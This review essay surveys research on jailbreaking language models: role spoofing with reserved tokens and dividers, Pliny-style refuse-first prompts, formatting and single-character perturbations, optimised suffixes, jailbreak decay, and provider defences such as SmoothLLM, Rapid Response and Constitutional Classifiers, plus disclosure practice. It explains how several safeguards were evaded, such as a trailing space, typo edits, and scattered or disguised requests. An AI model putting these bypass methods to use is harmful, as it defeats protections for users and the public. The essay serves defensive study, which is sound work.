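Ye and colleagues argue that style and other cues an attacker can write outweigh the role label. Zhan and colleagues argue that reserved tokens carry authority of their own, because the same forged text worked far better on three model families when its markers were reserved tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* argues that models use both content and structure, in proportions that vary by model.

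The evidence for the first two positions conflicts less than it seems. Ye and colleagues put a whole conversation under a user label, so the label could be hundreds of tokens away from the text that contradicted it, whereas Zhan and colleagues placed a forged marker right before the attacker's instruction. A model could rely heavily on a reserved token when it is nearby and still rely more on style when the token is distant.

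The groups also tested mostly different models, but both measured the Qwen3 family in detail. Their results there roughly agree, because Qwen3-8B responded mainly to the text of forged markers. Results from GLM models suggest that one family can be sensitive to both kinds of cue. Ye and colleagues' style-based attack succeeded 92% of the time on GLM-4.6, and GLM-4.5 had the largest identity gaps in Zhan and colleagues' tests.

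Style can't explain those gaps, because the attacker's words were the same in both encodings. Reserved tokens can't explain why rewording a forgery cut its success by 51 points, or why position affects the system score. I think the best current explanation is that models use a mixture of cues, which fits all of these results. But almost any result would fit some mixture, so a real test would require specifying how much weight a particular model gives each cue and checking the predictions on new combinations.

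An experiment could test whether style or reserved tokens matter more by varying an injected command's style and its marker's encoding separately on the same models. If style dominates, the encoding should matter little when the command already sounds like a user's. If reserved tokens dominate, a neutrally worded command should still succeed after a marker encoded as a reserved token.

### What follows for a row of dashes

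Under all of these accounts, a plain row of dashes would have little effect by itself, because it contains no reserved token, names no speaker, and resembles a user's writing no more than a web page's. In Ye and colleagues' agent experiment, the controls without a role signal mostly had low user scores. Some of the other frames varied their separators, but the researchers grouped the results by the role each frame claimed, so the results don't isolate the effect of a divider.

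Under the mixed account, dashes could still have a smaller effect. A line of dashes could suggest to the model that one piece of text has ended, and the style of the next piece could then suggest a new speaker. If so, dashes should have little effect before neutral text and more before text that sounds like a user's or like the model's own reasoning. A researcher could test this in an open-weight model by measuring role scores for the text that follows, with and without the dashes, and checking whether the model's behaviour also changes.

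Role confusion is an even weaker explanation for a jailbreak like Pliny's. The person typing the prompt already has the user's authority, and a divider doesn't label the text as coming from any other role. To support this explanation, one would have to show that the model treats the text after the divider as coming from a more trusted role, such as its own reasoning.

The work on the template region fits Pliny's refuse-first format better. If the decision to refuse depends mostly on activations just before the reply, it may have less influence on text later in the reply. Leong and colleagues didn't test this format, but under their account any success would come from delaying the answer, not from the dashes.

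## Why an exact trigger string stops working

Pliny says that many "dead" jailbreak prompts work again after a few retries or a small change of wording. This suggests that both the exact string and the model's refusals are fragile. Writers call both "brittle", so the word needs a separate definition for each.

A trigger is brittle if it stops working after a small change to the trigger or the model. Safety training is also brittle if slightly changing a harmless-looking format brings back behaviour the training was meant to remove.

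A trigger string and a model's safety training can both be brittle. As a toy example, suppose that someone can format a harmful request in a great many ways, and that the model complies with 1% of them, scattered at random. Someone who alters a working format has a 99% chance of losing the effect, so the trigger is brittle. But someone who tries 100 formats has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.99^100), so the safety training is brittle too. Real working formats aren't scattered at random, but the example shows why the failure of one string is little evidence about the others.

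### Formatting and task accuracy

Much of the evidence that small format changes matter comes from ordinary tests. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote rules that generate equivalent formats for the same task. The formats differed in things such as punctuation after a label, spacing between fields, capitalization and option numbering. The instructions and examples otherwise stayed the same.

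Across 53 tasks and several models, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst of ten random formats was 7.5 percentage points. LLaMA-2-13B's largest gap was 76 points. On one task, removing the colons after two labels raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. GPT-3.5 varied less, with a median gap of 6.4 points over 320 formats, but its largest gap was 56 points.

The effect of a small formatting change was also hard to predict. Sclar and colleagues took sets of three formats, each one change away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily across each set. It did in about a third of cases, which is what a random order would give.

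Those models date from 2023 or earlier. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested somewhat newer models. Their prompts contained a few solved examples followed by a new question, and they changed only the character separating the examples, trying 30 characters including the line break. The table gives the results on MMLU.

| Model | Lowest score (%) | Average (%) | Highest score (%) | Gap (points) |
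| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 | 39.8 | 52.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5 | 49.7 | 65.0 | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8 | 43.4 | 60.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2 | 73.7 | 80.2 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 69.3 | 78.6 | 45.6 |

These gaps depend on the two most extreme characters. GPT-4o's lowest score is about four standard deviations below its average, so one character seems to account for much of its gap. The gaps also depend on the test. On ARC-challenge, a set of school science questions, they were only 1.8 to 10.5 points for the four open-weight models.

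Su and colleagues found that the separator affects where a model attends. In a list lookup task, Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct entry 25% more attention when line breaks separated the examples than when spaces did. Naming the separator in the prompt raised Llama-3.1-70B's average score on a commonsense test from 52.2% to 77.8%, which suggests that the model had trouble identifying where each example ended. Training a smaller model on varied separators didn't help, possibly because the training data contained no prompts with examples in them.

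Both studies measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, not refusals. They show that meaningless punctuation can change a model's answers, so it could plausibly affect refusals too. But lower accuracy on exam questions doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more willing to answer dangerous questions.

### Random edits to optimised suffixes

The clearest examples of brittle triggers are optimised suffixes, which are computer-generated strings, usually gibberish, that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested suffixes from a well-known search method on two open-weight chat models. The attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. When the researchers randomly changed 10% of the characters in each suffix, at least one of the three kinds of edit they tried reduced the success rate to below 1%.

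SmoothLLM uses this weakness as a defence. It makes several copies of the incoming prompt, randomly edits each one, and runs the model on all of them. It then checks whether most of the replies are harmful and returns one that agrees with the majority. When it made more than six copies and replaced characters at random, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time on both models.

A short calculation shows when the vote helps. Suppose that each edited copy independently gets a safe reply with probability α, that there are ten copies, and that a tie counts as safe. The chance that the defence returns a safe reply is:

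P(safe) = Σ C(10, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(10 − *t*), summed from *t* = 5 to 10

The vote works well only if the edits usually disable the attack. If they disable it in 80% of copies, the defence returns a safe reply 99.4% of the time. If they disable it in only 40%, the figure is 36.7%, slightly worse than running a single edited copy.

Edits break gibberish more reliably than they break sentences, because a sentence with a few typos keeps its meaning. Robey and colleagues also tested PAIR, an attack in which another language model writes and revises prompts in ordinary language. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29, but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4.

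The edits also damage harmless prompts. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues suggested paraphrasing prompts instead, and *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) took up the idea, transforming the copies in ways that preserve their meaning. Tested on three models and three attacks, the method reportedly balanced safety and usefulness better than the other defences in the comparison.

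Pliny's prompts mix these types, placing a decorative line among instructions in ordinary words. Random edits could scramble the line but leave the instructions readable, so such a prompt might still work after edits that would disable an optimised suffix.

### One character at the end of the template

While working on another experiment, Lin, Brown and colleagues noticed that Vicuna answered harmful requests when a single space followed the chat template, just before the model's reply (*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, 2024). This is evidence that safety training is brittle. They then tested eight open-weight models on 100 harmful requests.

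| Model | Harmful replies, normal template (%) | Harmful replies, added space (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 3 | 100 |
| Guanaco-7B | 36 | 100 |
| Falcon-7B | 73 | 84 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | 21 | 58 |
| MPT-7B | 15 | 21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 |

Users of a hosted chatbot can't normally edit this part of the input, and Lin and colleagues describe their method as a probe rather than a practical attack. But a developer could easily make this mistake, and it would be hard to spot. The researchers counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as harmful, which matched their own judgment on 74 of 80 replies. MPT's six-point rise could easily be chance.

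They traced the effect to how tokenizers handle spaces. A tokenizer usually stores a space together with the word after it, so a lone space is an unusual token. In 10,000 samples of web text, the token after a lone space was most often a number. None of the models began a reply with a number under the normal template, but many did after the added space, as if they were starting a list. A reply that begins with a number skips the opening words of a refusal. This fits the finding by Leong and colleagues that refusals depend heavily on the last few template tokens, since the space comes between those tokens and the reply.

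The tokenizer can't be the whole explanation, because Vicuna, Guanaco and Llama 2 share one. But Llama 2 starts every reply with a space, which suggests its training had already covered this case. To test this, Lin and colleagues trained two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 examples, adding a space before each answer for one of them. With a space added to the template, that copy gave harmful replies to 23% of requests, compared with 99% for the other. It remained vulnerable to other punctuation marks, so the training had mostly fixed one trigger.

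Research in 2025 on "adversarial tokenization" found that refusals can weaken when exactly the same text is split into tokens differently.

### Why a string may fail on another model

Tokenizers and chat templates differ between models, so the same divider or role marker can become different tokens in two models. Even when the tokenizer is the same, training can determine whether the trigger works, as Vicuna and Llama 2 show.

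The accuracy studies support the same conclusion. Sclar and colleagues found that a format's performance on one model correlated only weakly with its performance on another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, the other model won by at least two points in a different format 14% of the time.

Jailbreak prompts written in ordinary language can transfer better. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 public jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets. They tested a selection on six models, using questions from 13 categories that OpenAI's policy restricted. Although people had originally written the prompts for ChatGPT, the most effective prompt for each model succeeded at least 91% of the time.

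The averages are less impressive because the models answered many of the questions without any jailbreak. The questions covered legal advice and political lobbying as well as malware.

| Model | No jailbreak (%) | Average with a jailbreak (%) | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0 | 68.5 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4 | 44.2 | 68.5 | 24.3 |
| Vicuna | 47.7 | 65.6 | 17.9 |
| ChatGLM | 59.7 | 68.1 | 8.4 |
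| PaLM 2 | 52.8 | 55.5 | 2.7 |
| Dolly | 85.7 | 87.0 | 1.3 |

The prompts helped most on OpenAI's models. They could help little on Dolly, which answered almost everything without them. They could have helped much more on PaLM 2, but the average prompt barely did. A few prompts transferred very well, but many did not.

Lin and colleagues note that earlier researchers found optimised gibberish suffixes that worked across model families, including on closed models. A string often fails on a second model, but not always, and its failure doesn't show that the second model is safer.

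### How long public jailbreak prompts lasted

A model can also change while its product name stays the same. Shen and colleagues tested this by running the same two groups of jailbreak prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. One group had 55 prompts from the 11 largest families of similar jailbreaks, and the other had 129 prompts from smaller families.

| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak (%) | Large families, average (%) | Large families, best prompt (%) | Small families, average (%) | Small families, best prompt (%) |
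| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 | 64.4 | 100.0 |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 99.7 | 61.4 | 100.0 |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6 | 10.3 | 47.7 | 16.2 | 86.7 |

The jailbreak success rate barely changed between March and June, then fell sharply by November. This looks more like a deliberate change than gradual ageing, although three versions are too few to rule out a steady decline between June and November. On the November version, a typical jailbreak prompt worked less well than using no jailbreak. The model also refused harmless questions, such as 1 + 1, inside jailbreak prompts that had stopped working. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak prompts themselves.

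That safeguard was also brittle. Adding typing errors to 5% of the words raised the average success rate from 10.3% to 38.8%. The researchers tried several altered versions of each prompt, often seven or more, so some of the increase may come from the extra attempts. Three prompts from the smaller families succeeded more than 80% of the time without any alteration.

*JailbreakRadar* (2024) tested attacks every two weeks on the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then available. On GPT-3.5, every attack except PAIR became less successful over time, with small fluctuations after a major update. The paper suggests that minor model updates caused these fluctuations, but random variation between runs could also explain them. Results on GPT-4 were more stable. PAIR writes new prompts instead of relying on a fixed one, so its result on GPT-3.5 is consistent with fixed strings losing effectiveness faster,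 but one method is weak evidence.

Jailbreak prompts also changed as people wrote new ones. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected jailbreak prompts from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month of data. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The prompts therefore drifted, but slowly enough that the detector still caught most of them.

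Piet and colleagues' daily mix doesn't measure how long a prompt kept working on a chatbot. They based much of it on users' votes on a jailbreak website, and because votes accumulate, an old prompt could stay popular in the data after it had stopped working. Shen and colleagues' longest-lived example was one of five prompts that succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It had been online for more than 240 days, but that doesn't show that it worked throughout.

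### A patch or a run of bad luck

Most people who report that a trigger has stopped working haven't run hundreds of tests. They have tried it a few times and seen it fail, which can happen without any patch. Suppose that a string succeeds 20% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance of ten failures in a row is:

0.8^10 ≈ 0.107

If an unchanged string works 20% of the time, about 11% of people who try it ten times will see only failures. The chance of seeing only failures drops below 5% after 14 tries and below 1% after 21. If the string works 5% of the time, it takes 59 tries for that chance to drop below 5%.

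Reversing the calculation gives a plausible upper limit for an unknown success rate. If a string fails *n* times in a row, the highest success rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is 26% for ten failures and 3% for 100. Ten failures are therefore too few to distinguish a string that has stopped working from one that still works one time in five.

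The attempts also have to be independent. If the model always picks its most probable token, repeating the same prompt will usually produce the same reply, so ten failures may provide no more evidence than one. Attempts in the same conversation affect each other because the model processes its earlier refusals again each time.

The conclusion also depends on how likely a patch was before the test. Suppose a patch would stop the string completely, and an unpatched string would still succeed 20% of the time. If the chance of a patch was 50% before the test, ten failures raise it to about 90%. If it was 10%, they raise it to about 51%. News that a provider has just updated its filters can therefore make a patch a much more likely explanation for the same ten failures.

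If the provider still offers an older version of the model, testing the string on it is more informative than repeating the test on the new one. If the string succeeds 20 times out of 100 on the old version and never on the new one, bad luck is not a reasonable explanation. But the update may have disabled the string by accident, for example by changing how the model responds to unusual formatting. If the string fails on both versions, a new filter in front of both could be responsible.

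Replacing the harmful request in the old prompt with a harmless question helps to distinguish a targeted patch from an accident. If a model normally answers 1 + 1 but refuses to inside the prompt, the model or a filter is probably reacting to the prompt itself. If the model answers the sum and refuses only the harmful request, the string may have lost its effect by accident, or the developer may have trained the model to refuse that request more reliably.

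## What providers change when a trigger becomes public

When a trigger string spreads online, the provider can respond in several ways, from filtering for the string to training the model further. Users can't easily tell them apart, because the old prompt stops working in every case, and providers seldom explain which change they made. OpenAI patched Pliny's GPT-4o prompt, but VentureBeat's account doesn't include the method. Shen and colleagues had to infer the safeguard in GPT-3.5 from its refusal to answer 1 + 1.

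A provider can also make a prompt less effective without visibly refusing it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced hidden safeguards against customers who use the model to develop competing ones. Willison (2026) quotes a passage in which the company lists possible methods, including altering the prompt and steering the model's activations, and estimates that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic said its safeguards against cyber and biological misuse would be visible. Still, a worse answer after an update could come from a change the provider never showed the user.

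The table lists the main responses from shallowest to deepest. The times are rough estimates based on the work involved, since providers rarely publish them.

| Response | What it acts on | Time to ship | Cost to ordinary users | What it leaves unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block a string | Characters or tokens in the prompt | Hours | Innocent prompts with the same string fail | Variants of the string |
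| Normalise the input | Characters or tokens in the prompt | Hours to days | Small changes to code, tables and logs | Requests in ordinary words |
| Train a classifier on variants | The whole prompt | Days to weeks | Some false refusals | Attacks unlike the training examples |
| Monitor the output | The reply, as the model writes it | Days to weeks | Interrupted replies and extra computing | Replies in disguise |
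| Restrict accounts | A customer's behaviour over time | Hours, once someone notices the misuse | Stored data, identity checks and mistaken bans | New accounts and other companies' models |
| Retrain the model | The model's weights | Weeks to months | Possible changes in unrelated answers | Phrasings that the training didn't reach |

### A filter for rows of dashes

A string filter compares each prompt with a list of forbidden patterns. It needs no training, so an engineer could write one within an hour of seeing a trigger on social media. OpenAI's filters against repeated tokens are the best-documented example, although Dropbox's engineers had to work out the rules by testing the filters.

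Suppose that a provider receives 10 million prompts a day and that 2% contain a row of dashes. That is a plausible share, because Markdown (a simple formatting language) uses dashes in tables and dividers, and programmers use them to separate blocks of code. A blanket filter would block this many prompts a day:

10,000,000 × 0.02 = 200,000

If 200 of these are jailbreak attempts, 99.9% of the blocked prompts are innocent. If there are 20,000 attempts, 90% are still innocent.

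In long conversations, a filter that checked the whole input could also block a user's message because of a divider line the model wrote earlier. Models often put these lines in their replies, which become part of the input at the next turn.

The provider could instead block only the exact decorative line from a known jailbreak. Very few innocent prompts would contain it, except those discussing the jailbreak, but an attacker could get past the filter by changing one symbol. A compromise is to combine conditions, for example by blocking a row of dashes only when the prompt also tells the model to refuse before answering. If 0.1% of innocent prompts contain such an instruction and the two features are independent, about 200 innocent prompts a day meet both conditions, a thousand times fewer than with the blanket filter. But an attacker could get past the combined filter by changing either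 feature.

### Cleaning the input instead of rejecting it

Normalising means rewriting the prompt into a standard form before the model processes it. A provider could shorten every long row of dashes to three, collapse repeated words, or encode typed role markers as ordinary tokens, as the tokenizer option does. All 200,000 prompts in the example would then reach the model.

In most Markdown documents, the shorter row would still work as a divider, but other formats depend on its length. In reStructuredText, a format for technical documentation, the line under a heading has to be at least as long as the heading, so shortening it could lead to a wrong answer when a user asks why a file failed to display. The provider could avoid some of this damage by leaving code blocks unchanged, but then an attacker could put the trigger in one.

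Normalising also leaves the request itself unchanged. In a prompt like Pliny's, it removes the user's copy of the divider but can't reliably stop the model from writing one in its reply.

A related kind of filter rejects very unpredictable (high-perplexity) text. It can catch gibberish suffixes, but Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rapid Response* that several attack methods produce fluent text that passes. A plain row of dashes would probably pass too, because it is common in ordinary documents.

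### Rapid Response

Peng and colleagues wanted a defence that could learn from a few successful attacks and block others of the same kind. They assumed that a provider can recognise harmful replies in a later review, even if it can't while the model is writing them. The provider takes a jailbreak it finds this way and has a language model generate many prompts in the same style that make different harmful requests. It then uses these prompts to improve a filter on incoming prompts.

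The researchers tested this in 2024 with six jailbreak strategies against GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each strategy, they attempted to generate 1,000 variants. They compared five ways of using the variants, including these two:

- A language model wrote regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, and refined them until they caught the attacks but few harmless prompts.
- The researchers trained Llama-Guard-2-8B, a model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, on the attacks, the variants and harmless prompts.

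After training on one example of each strategy, the classifier reduced attack success by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kind and more than 15 on altered versions of the strategies. For an attack that originally succeeded half the time, reductions of this size would leave success rates of about 0.2% and 3.3%, respectively.

Regular expressions also worked well at first, reducing the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold after one example. But they lost much more of their effectiveness on altered attacks than the trained classifier did. Both methods had learned from the same attacks and variants, so the difference is direct evidence of this weakness in string filters.

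Much of the classifier's success came from generating variants. Averaged over familiar and altered versions, attacks succeeded 12% of the time without the variants and about 1.3% with the full set. The regular expressions improved by only about half. False refusals rose with every method, though only slightly with the trained classifier.

None of the six strategies relied on a divider line, so the factors of 240 and 15 don't predict how well the method would stop one. The researchers also chose the altered attacks in advance. Someone who knew how the filter worked could search for gaps in it, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study this. They note in their introduction that attackers had broken other leading defences within hours of release.

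### Checking the answer as well as the prompt

An output filter can catch a harmful answer whatever formatting trigger produced it. If a divider gets the model to continue after a refusal, a filter that checks the rest of the reply can still block the harmful text.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, which has one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the classifiers should allow and block. It might permit high-school chemistry but forbid help with buying restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples for each rule, and the developers add translations, paraphrases and versions in known jailbreak styles before training the classifiers on the full set. To cover a new danger, the developers can change the rules and generate new data.

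After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate is too high. The user therefore doesn't have to wait for the whole reply to be finished and checked.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. Participants had to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

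One reported attempt seemed to have succeeded, but the cause was a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply. Although the error affected only the test system, it shows that a good classifier can fail because of the code around it.

The early version, which underwent the 3,000 hours of human testing, also refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a version that needed less computing and tested it automatically on attacks it hadn't been trained on. The new version refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by 23.7%.

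### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in the earlier design. An attacker could hide a harmful request from the prompt classifier by scattering it through a long harmless text. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that couldn't read the prompt. These tricks also made the model less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split and disguised text.

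The new design uses an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the reply together with the prompt. To save compute, a linear probe first checks the model's own activations, and a separate classifier examines only the exchanges that the probe flags, about 5.5% of traffic. The final score combines the outputs of the probe and the classifier. The table compares this production system with earlier designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

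| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Refusals on real traffic (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The saving in computing is large and easy to verify. The refusal rate improved less than the paper's main comparison suggests, which is 0.05% against the 0.38% reported in 2025. The previous-generation system in the table already refused only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Still, a provider with 10 million prompts a day would stop 5,000 of them at the 0.05% rate, some of them real attacks, compared with 200,000 using the dash filter.

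The gain in security is hard to estimate from one vulnerability. Testing found about a quarter as many vulnerabilities per query in the production system as in the last generation, but if the two were equally vulnerable, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding no more than one of the 14 vulnerabilities in the new one. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and rewards partway through the series, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

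None of the attackers found a universal jailbreak for the production system in about 1,700 hours. Participants in the bounty programme also found none for the two-stage version, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools. Finding no universal jailbreak in a bounty programme is therefore weak evidence about what a better-equipped team could do.

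### Accounts, stored data and retraining

Filters check one prompt or conversation at a time, but a provider can also look for patterns across many. A customer who submits hundreds of versions of a refused request is probably testing the safeguards, even if every attempt fails. The provider can then limit or close the account without knowing which string the customer will try next.

A ban takes effect quickly, but a provider may detect misuse only after some attempts have succeeded. A New York Times article republished by The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's monitoring uncovered Chinese state-sponsored hackers after they had used Claude against roughly 30 companies and government agencies. Experts in the article warn that the volume of activity is high and that companies are wary of banning legitimate users.

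Providers need records to monitor how their models are used. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this hurt its relations with them. By September, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company was planning a system that would store the data in infrastructure the customer controls. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use the model with no data retention.

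Retraining changes the model itself, so it can make a refusal more likely even when a filter misses the prompt. It is slower than adding a filter because the developer has to prepare examples, train the model and check that its other abilities haven't suffered. It can also teach the model to refuse anything that resembles the known trigger. From outside, that would look much like a string filter, so even if a refused sum suggests a targeted patch, it doesn't show whether the provider retrained the model or added a filter.

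### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to an archived copy of Anthropic's launch post, the company had deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards stricter than ideal.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from both models. The company couldn't immediately check customers' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details but seemed to be a response to a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no provider could currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and that the same standard would halt almost all new releases.

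According to AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, a summary of reporting by WIRED, the White House wanted Fable 5 kept offline unless Anthropic could show that nobody could bypass its guardrails. AInauten also reports that the National Security Agency had found ways to disable some of them. Anthropic's posts don't confirm either claim. When the government cleared Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

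The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the patch. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The other models Anthropic tested could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

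Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. The company admitted that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

This patch is unusually well documented. The model returned with its new classifier 19 days after the government's order, although most public triggers wouldn't get that much attention. The 99% figure describes the technique in Amazon's report. It is comparable to Rapid Response's result on familiar attacks, and Anthropic gives no figure for altered ones. Anthropic also wrote that making any model fully robust is probably impossible, so it evidently hadn't offered the guarantee that WIRED described, whatever the government finally accepted.

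### Adjusting a filter that blocks too much

Anthropic intentionally makes its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak has to get past this margin before it reaches anything dangerous, so a small gap in the filter may expose only harmless material. The margin also makes the classifiers more likely to block legitimate users whose work resembles an attack.

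The margin initially covered almost all of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Users with questions about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most, while professional work in areas such as virology remained blocked.

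Anthropic reported 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives in Fable 5.1, released in September. It attributed part of this drop to a rule change that allowed the model to find software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them, though it didn't say how much. A lower false-positive rate can therefore mean that a classifier has become more accurate, that the provider allows more, or both.

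### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards before and after models are released, which provides a useful check on the companies' own results. It found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

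Penligent, a security company, summarized the system card (the safety report published with a model) for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next flagship model. The summary, *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, states that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in each of several rounds of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks reportedly worked in long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the model seemed to perform as well as usual while jailbroken. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues had found that some jailbreaks make a model much less capable.

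Penligent also reports that OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks. In the system card, OpenAI says it generally does this and then retests. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on one A100 chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. AISI still found new ones, which suggests that a large search doesn't cover every route, but this doesn't show how many remained after the fixes.

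Safeguards had nevertheless improved over several generations of models. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI found the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, although every system it tested was vulnerable. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said his team, which had worked with most frontier developers, had also broken every frontier model it tested, but with much more effort than before.

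More capable models weren't necessarily harder to jailbreak. Davies reported that scores on capability tests explained less than 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance (R² = 0.097), and he credited developers' investment in safeguards for the improvement. A public trigger may therefore fail on a new model because of a better filter, rather than because the model better understands what to refuse.

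### Reporting a jailbreak without publishing it

A provider can patch only the triggers it knows about. Publishing a trigger on social media alerts the provider but also gives the trigger to everyone else before a patch exists. Some people keep their jailbreaks secret so companies won't fix them. The main alternative to publishing is to report the jailbreak privately, often through a bug bounty, in which a company pays for reports of weaknesses.

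*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that the channels for reporting jailbreaks are inadequate. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements that can prevent them from warning another company with the same weakness. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

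Both authors work with people who test models, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers, so they have an interest in better terms. But their descriptions of the programmes' rules are specific enough to check. They also acknowledge an exception, Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which doesn't pay researchers but requires no such agreement and lets them inform other companies.

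Secrecy also makes claims hard to judge. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a recent universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, but they don't describe the method or the tests. The jailbreak may or may not be one of AISI's findings. A claim to have found a universal jailbreak, made without releasing the prompt, remains unverified until the provider or an independent tester reproduces it. A screenshot of one answer doesn't show that the technique works on most requests.

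Companies also decide for themselves how serious a report is. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. It scores what an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many tasks the technique works on, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily someone could obtain the technique. Reviewers can raise the resulting level but not lower it. If the attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

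A famous divider line would score high for availability because anyone can copy it. But the complete prompt would remain at CJS-0 if it produced only rude lyrics or information that other tools already provide. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, and a provider following it may knowingly leave a public trigger unpatched. The scoring also favours Anthropic's view of the Fable 5 case, because the company had argued that other models could do the same things.

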